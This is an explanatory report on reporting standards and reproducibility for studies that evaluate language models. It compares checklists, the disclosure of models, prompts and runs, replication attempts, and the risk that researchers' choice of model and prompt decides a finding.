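| Exclusions and random draw | The authors picked easy questions, or claim a result for the whole exam after testing only text. |
| Separate requests | One question gave away the answer to another. |
| Prompt and how the authors chose it | The wording favoured certain answers, or the authors tuned it on the test questions. |
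| Five runs, averaged | The authors reported only their best run. |
| Rule for unreadable replies | The authors dropped failed replies, or the program rejected correct ones. |
| Interval across questions | The authors counted 250 replies as 250 separate questions. |
| Candidates' score on the same questions | The authors compared the model with people who took an easier or harder test. |
| Every answer and mark | The answer key or the grading program was wrong. |

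The same replies could be reported in several ways. Counting only the questions that GPT-4o got right in every run gives 68%, and counting those it got right at least once gives 92%. Treating all 250 replies as independent would shrink the interval to about 75% to 85%. A reader of the original sentence couldn't tell which method was used.

The full entry takes a little over 200 words, which is short enough for most journals. But to gather some of the facts in it, the authors had to pay for five runs and needed the exam board's help to get the candidates' results on each question.

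### Required or recommended

The standards differ in how firmly they require these facts. Park and colleagues encourage researchers to report as many relevant items as possible. Gallifant and colleagues call their items minimum recommendations, but want journals to enforce them. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that editors reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three core items.

A flexible standard is easier to apply to different kinds of study, but authors with little space may skip anything optional. Many already leave out the exact model version, as Suh and colleagues found in radiology.

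Reviewers don't always agree on what is essential either. In Korn and colleagues' survey, 98% of respondents thought it essential to name the model, 82% to give the exact version, and only 55% to justify the wording of a prompt. Justifying the wording is also a "must" in the final guideline, but an author could reasonably treat it as a weaker obligation than giving the exact version.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the prompt to publish. According to Baltes and colleagues, a separate guideline for human-computer interaction research lets authors choose which prompts to disclose based on how much each one matters to the paper's claims. Baltes and colleagues want fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. The case for fuller disclosure is stronger for a test of accuracy, where every answer depends on the prompt, while selective disclosure makes more sense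 for a study of an app with dozens of minor prompts.

Standards for exam studies could let authors omit expensive steps, such as repeated runs, if they explain why, as STREAM does for human baselines. Facts the authors already know, such as the model snapshot and the test dates, take one line each to report, so there is little reason to make them optional.

### Adding an open model to the test

Baltes and colleagues also recommend testing an open model alongside a commercial one. Korn and colleagues say only that authors should compare several models, which could all be commercial. None of the other checklists in the table requires an open model.

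An open model provides a reference point that outlasts the GPT-4o snapshot from the pharmacy study. If the authors also tested a Llama model and saved a copy, another team can run that copy with the same questions, prompt and grading program. If Llama's score is about the same, the rest of the test probably works as the authors described. If the score differs, the description has an error or omission that may also affect the GPT-4o score.

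Publishing the code and data doesn't remove the need for such a check. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of 85 software engineering papers, 18 of which had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

The recommended comparison with an open model can require powerful hardware. One study that Park and colleagues quote needed three high-end graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run a large Llama model, although a smaller version ran on one. An open model's results also can't confirm GPT-4o's answers. The comparison is therefore a good recommendation for a technical study, but it would be unreasonable to reject a hospital's test of ChatGPT for lacking one.

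### Publishing the questions without spoiling them

Openness can conflict with protection against contamination. One study that Park and colleagues cite as an example of good reporting argues that GPT-4 had probably not seen its questions because the public has no access to them. Publishing the questions would rule out that argument for the next model.

Korn and colleagues allow authors to print a prompt template, with a placeholder where each question goes. Readers then see the exact instructions and answer format, while the questions stay private. Authors can also publish the letter the model chose for each numbered question and how it was marked.

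Releasing the full replies is riskier, because a chatbot often repeats much of the question in its explanation. But without them, readers can't check whether the program extracted the right letter from each one. Authors can reduce this problem by having someone outside the team compare a sample of the replies with the recorded letters.

STREAM offers a more formal solution. Developers can leave details that could help people misuse a model out of a public report, as long as they show them to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report. The same arrangement could protect exam questions. An exam board could confirm that the questions, key and marks match the paper's description. Readers would have to trust the board, so it shouldn't have a stake in the result.

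Holding back a random part of the test, as the pharmacy study does, allows a later check for contamination, but the check works poorly with only 50 questions. Suppose a new model gets 38 of the 40 published questions right and 8 of the 10 private ones. The gap is 15 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With 400 published and 100 private questions, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the gap was not due to chance. A small study gains little from holding questions back unless it can combine them with those from other studies.

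### Too many checklists

A researcher who tests a chatbot's medical advice in 2026 could reasonably use METRICS, MI-CLEAR-LLM, TRIPOD-LLM or CHART. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) adds another consensus checklist. Filling in all five would mean entering many of the same facts several times. A researcher allowed to choose just one might pick the easiest, and audits based on different checklists are hard to compare.

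The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. A nursing exam study doesn't need STREAM's questions about weapons, and a developer's safety report doesn't need TRIPOD-LLM's items on patient records. Park and colleagues present MI-CLEAR-LLM as a supplement to broader guidelines, and Korn and colleagues describe their own list the same way. These different purposes explain why the lists have different special items, but not why each has its own wording for the model, the date and the prompt.

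Gringras and Salahshoor suggest adding a common "Core 3" to the existing guidelines. It consists of the exact model identifier, the reasoning mode, and a statement of whether the paper's claims concern the best models available, models in ordinary use, or one particular tier. They estimate that these would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, and suggest that journals ask for them in the online submission form.

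The paper and the separate VERSIO-AI specification give different grounds for rejecting a submission without review, and the authors acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two. The specification uses the model identifier and the test date. These are better criteria for an editor, who can check both in seconds, whereas judging whether a submission's claims fit its model takes some expertise.

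Two or three facts are too few to interpret a score. The core reporting items for accuracy tests should also include how the model was accessed, the settings, the prompt, the number of questions and runs, and the grading rule. Existing lists contain wording for these. An exam study that followed both MI-CLEAR-LLM and the relevant parts of STREAM would report 12 of the 14 facts in the comparison table, all except how the questions were sampled and the model's output for each one.

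Such a core could go into TRIPOD-LLM rather than a new checklist. Gallifant and colleagues planned for a panel to meet every three months to consider public comments and add, merge or drop items. Frequent changes would make it unclear which version of the guideline a study followed, so they ask researchers to cite the one they used.

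## How far better reporting changes results

A fuller methods section lets other people repeat or reanalyse a study, and they sometimes reach a different conclusion, but it doesn't change the original score by itself. Checklists help only if authors follow them, and even a fully described study can be badly designed or impossible to repeat.

### Prompting techniques tested again

Researchers have reported that certain additions to a prompt make language models reason better or worse. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested five of these findings on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They hand-picked 150 questions from each of five reasoning tests because many of the published items contained errors. They ran all the experiments in June 2024 at temperature 0 and double-checked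 the marking by hand.

| Addition to the prompt | Original claim | Average change in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy improved by 36% | 0% |
| Telling the model to act as an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | +1% |
| An emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | Performance improved by 115% | +1% |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | −1% in both cases |
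| Repeating the question | Accuracy improved by 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant gain for the two Llama 3 models only |

The published results were enough to cast doubt on the emotional appeal. Its inventors had tried 11 appeals and emphasised the results of the best one. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the results for all 11 and found an improvement of 2.6%. They could do this only because the original paper also included the weaker results.

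The step-by-step result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's replies already averaged 531 characters without the instruction, so it was probably writing out its reasoning anyway. The original claim may have been true of 2022 models but no longer hold because developers trained newer ones to reason unprompted. However, GPT-3.5 often didn't reason unprompted, and the instruction still didn't improve its results significantly, which counts against that explanation.

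The new test was also too small to rule out modest gains. Its statistics suggest that the team treated the answers with and without each addition as separate samples, although both sets answered the same questions. With 750 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, such a comparison would detect a gain of 2.7 points only about a quarter of the time. Finding no benefit from repeating the question to GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence against the original result. The evidence against a 36% gain is much stronger, at least for models from 2024.

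### Reruns with the original code

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, the work that Baltes and colleagues cite, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published studies using the original materials. Of 69 software engineering papers that had used OpenAI models, five had usable materials. The team repeated each of these five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They partly reproduced the results of two studies and did not reproduce those of the other three.

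The largest discrepancy came from a study of how well GPT-4 translates programs from one language to another. The original paper reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python, but the rate never exceeded 56% in 15 reruns. The paper didn't name the snapshot, so the team used the one from June 2023. The gap could come from a different snapshot, differences in the rebuilt software, or a mistake in the original. Nobody can tell which, though naming the snapshot would at least have settled the first possibility.

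In at least four of the five reruns, the team had to use a snapshot that differed, or may have differed, from the original. "Not reproducible" here means that the published materials no longer produce the published numbers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build on the results, but it doesn't show that the numbers were wrong.

Noisy results also made the reproduction test easier to pass. Angermeir and colleagues counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of their reruns. In a study of GPT-3.5's ability to find security flaws, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so almost any plausible figure would have passed. In a study with much steadier results, a published score of 0.857 failed because the reruns scored 0.862 or higher.

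### What counts as the same result

The political scientists Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) propose a more careful test in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. They argue that nobody should expect identical outputs from a language model, so the original researchers should run the task several times and report the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set beforehand, such as within two standard deviations of the original average.

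Their example is Gemma 4, an open model from Google, which labelled political advertisements in three runs. It scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy where 1 is perfect. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so a replication would have to score between roughly 0.511 and 0.515. A score of 0.509 would fail, although the difference would hardly matter to anyone using the labels. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. A margin based on the smallest difference that would change the conclusion seems better than one based on the spread alone, because it applies the same standard to models however much their scores vary between runs.

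Two runs can have the same F1 score but assign different categories to the same advertisements. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore want replications to compare the labels on individual texts and the results of any later statistical analysis. They also warn that a model can be consistently wrong. Gemma's scores, for example, stayed close to 0.51 across runs, which is mediocre.

They add, fairly, that critics often hold language models to a higher standard than human coders, who also disagree with each other and with their own earlier work. One influential study compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers, which made the workers look more consistent than several separate pools might have.

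### When the choice of model decides the finding

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and look for differences between groups. For example, they might have a model label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the result of such a test depends on the model and prompt.

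The researchers took 37 human-labelled tasks from published research and had 18 models label the same texts, using at least five prompts per task. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

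| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B (one of the smallest models) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where the human labels showed none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missing a difference | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Reversing a difference | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

overall risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

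GPT-4o did better only because it missed fewer differences and got their direction wrong less often. It reported false differences about as often as a model small enough to run on a laptop.

These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels gave 0.04, the study counted an error, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained frequent far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the risk.

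Deliberate selection would be much more damaging. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Some false findings are to be expected with at least 90 combinations to try, but the figure was still 69.7% when Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models. A paper that reported only the combination that produced a significant difference could mislead readers even if it described that combination perfectly.

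The study is about models used as research tools, so its error rates don't apply to exam scores. They are more relevant to evaluations that use one model to judge another, because those also draw conclusions from a model's labels.

### An audit of one ranking

Reanalysis can weaken a conclusion without any new data. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited a small study of the author's own. It had asked eight open models, including two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and ranked them by how consistently they produced the same list. The measure of consistency was the Jaccard index:

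Jaccard index = items in both lists / items in either list

The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. The audit then examined seven claims and assumptions behind the study. Only the claim that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. That model stayed last in 99% of 10,000 random resamples of the prompts. The top model kept its place in only 68%, as expected for a score based on three prompts.

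Small decisions about the analysis also affected other results. Some prompts were tested in more than one round, and the share of model-prompt combinations that gave identical lists every time was either 27.6% or 20.5%, depending on which of two reasonable rules was used to combine the rounds. An earlier version of the study also described models from two Chinese companies as inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim because the likelier explanation was a 60-second time limit in the study's own software, which cut off models that reason at length.

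The result of one out of seven can't be used to estimate how many published claims would survive, because the study was unusually small and some of the seven were assumptions that few readers would have accepted, such as that a consistent answer is a correct one. But the audit does show that a tidy ranking can hide choices that readers would not think to ask about.

Larger corrections have also varied in their effect. After reanalysis, GPT-4 still passed the bar exam, though at a lower rank, but its perfect score on the MIT curriculum was invalidated. Critics tend to re-examine results that already look surprising, so these cases can't show how often the results of an ordinary ChatGPT paper would change.

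### Do checklists change what authors report?

There is little direct evidence on the new checklists beyond Suh and colleagues' comparison of radiology papers, which found no improvement in the first months of TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM. There seems to be no comparable study of CHART. Two studies of related checklists provide indirect evidence. *TRIPOD statement* covers the original 2015 TRIPOD guideline, and *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* covers its 2024 extension to AI.

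| Checklist | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Radiology papers with the exact model version | 26.6% of 124 | 28.7% of 122 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Orthopaedic surgery abstracts with the numbers of participants and outcomes | 32.7% of 214 | 39.9% of 308 |
| TRIPOD | Average share of checklist items reported | 74% | 76% |

All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. The orthopaedic comparison had 18 months of follow-up, far more than the radiology one, and still found no abstract that met all four of its criteria. The share of radiology papers that gave only example prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%, while the share that gave full prompts fell. Some authors may have started giving examples instead of full prompts, perhaps because their prompts had become longer.

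Reporting has improved more over longer periods. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials that dates from 1996. The average share of items reported rose from 27.3% for 1966–1990 to 33.9% for the 1990s and 57.0% for 2010–2024. Important gaps remained, and across the whole period only 2.2% of papers listed where to find the trial's protocol.

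CONSORT may explain some of the improvement, but journals also began to require trial registration and moved online, where space is less limited. Reporting can also improve without a checklist. In *Machine learning in vascular surgery*, the share of TRIPOD items reported was 36.8% for papers from 1991–2000, 40.2% for the next decade and 43.0% for 2011–2021. The first increase came before TRIPOD existed. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) shows that papers on using language models for literature reviews have reported more about their evaluations since 2023, but it can't attribute the increase to any standard.

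Many researchers agree with reporting standards but don't follow them. Korn and colleagues found that only 16.4% of software engineering papers reported the exact model version, although most of the researchers they surveyed called it essential. Another checklist explaining why versions matter is unlikely to help much unless reviewers send back papers that omit them.

### Careful studies with facts still missing

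Some recent studies follow the new standards closely. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024, using GPT-4o, and in August 2026, using a model called ChatGPT-5.6 Luna. They completed the CHART checklist, gave the exact dates, opened a new chat for each question and published every answer word for word. But they used the ChatGPT website, where the technical settings "were unavailable", and they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had searched the web on its own.

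The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, which was not significant (p = 0.125). Four answers had improved and none had got worse. With only four changes, the study's test can't give a p-value below 0.125. Even if every change is an improvement, a significant result takes at least six. Only eight answers had been inaccurate in 2024, so the study could hardly have confirmed an improvement in accuracy unless ChatGPT had corrected nearly all of them.

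The two urologists who marked the answers also knew which year each came from. The average quality rating they gave rose from 3.75 to 4.82 out of 5, and some of that increase could be because they expected a newer model to do better. Because the answers are public, other doctors could mark them again without knowing the year. But nobody can now find out how much GPT-4o's answers would have varied if the researchers had asked each question several times.

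Researchers who use an API have more control but still may not know exactly which version of a model they tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, put 30 questions about vision loss to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and four rival models on 15 August 2026. They listed each model's API name, switched off web search and hid the models' identities from the three raters. They wrote "not verified" in the exact snapshot column for all five models. This is more useful than leaving the snapshot out, because readers then know that a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" may not identify a fixed version.

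Li and colleagues also asked each question only once and acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the answers were stable. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested advice on a vaginal infection, includes a warning that its results don't establish stable rankings. Such caveats keep careful readers from overinterpreting a table, but they don't make it more informative. For the vision study, four more runs would have produced 600 more replies. A program could have collected these easily, and most of the work would have been in marking them.

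### Remedies beyond disclosure

**Journal enforcement** improves reporting only if someone checks that authors comply. In *TRIPOD statement*, papers in journals that required authors to follow the guideline reported no more than papers elsewhere. Computer science conferences award badges to papers when reviewers judge their code and data reusable. Angermeir and colleagues found that, a year later, about half of these sets of materials were incomplete, didn't run or lacked adequate instructions. They suggest automatic checks before human review.

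Archiving outputs brings the most benefit for the least effort. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the hosting company had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models. Sarkar could still audit the results because 293 complete replies had been saved, and estimates that half the paper could not have been checked without them.

Open models can outlast the companies that host them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model such as Gemma 3 and run it, though the results might differ slightly from the hosted version's. Sarkar is therefore too pessimistic in writing that nobody can re-examine the withdrawn models. Researchers may lose little by choosing an open model for labelling texts, because the best ones in the study by Baumann and colleagues had an overall risk of 31.5%, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

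**Preregistration** means publishing the plan before collecting the data. It stops researchers from trying dozens of prompts and reporting only the one that worked, but the planned prompt may still be a poor one. The 31% risk for the best models is an average over reasonable choices, so researchers who commit to one choice in advance still face it. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering several combinations of model and prompt and reporting them all. They also found that analysing just 100 human labels, with no model labels, cut false findings to about 10%, although a sample that small misses many real differences.

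Providers decide how long old model snapshots remain available. Of the 18 software engineering studies whose materials had at first looked complete, five were hard to rerun because models had been retired, six had missing files, and six didn't specify the versions of other software. Some had several of these problems, so longer access would have made only some of the reruns possible. It would matter more for the many medical papers that appear more than a year after the release of the model they tested, because their readers may have little time left to repeat the work. Providers could help without keeping every old model running for the public, for example by giving researchers occasional access to retired snapshots.
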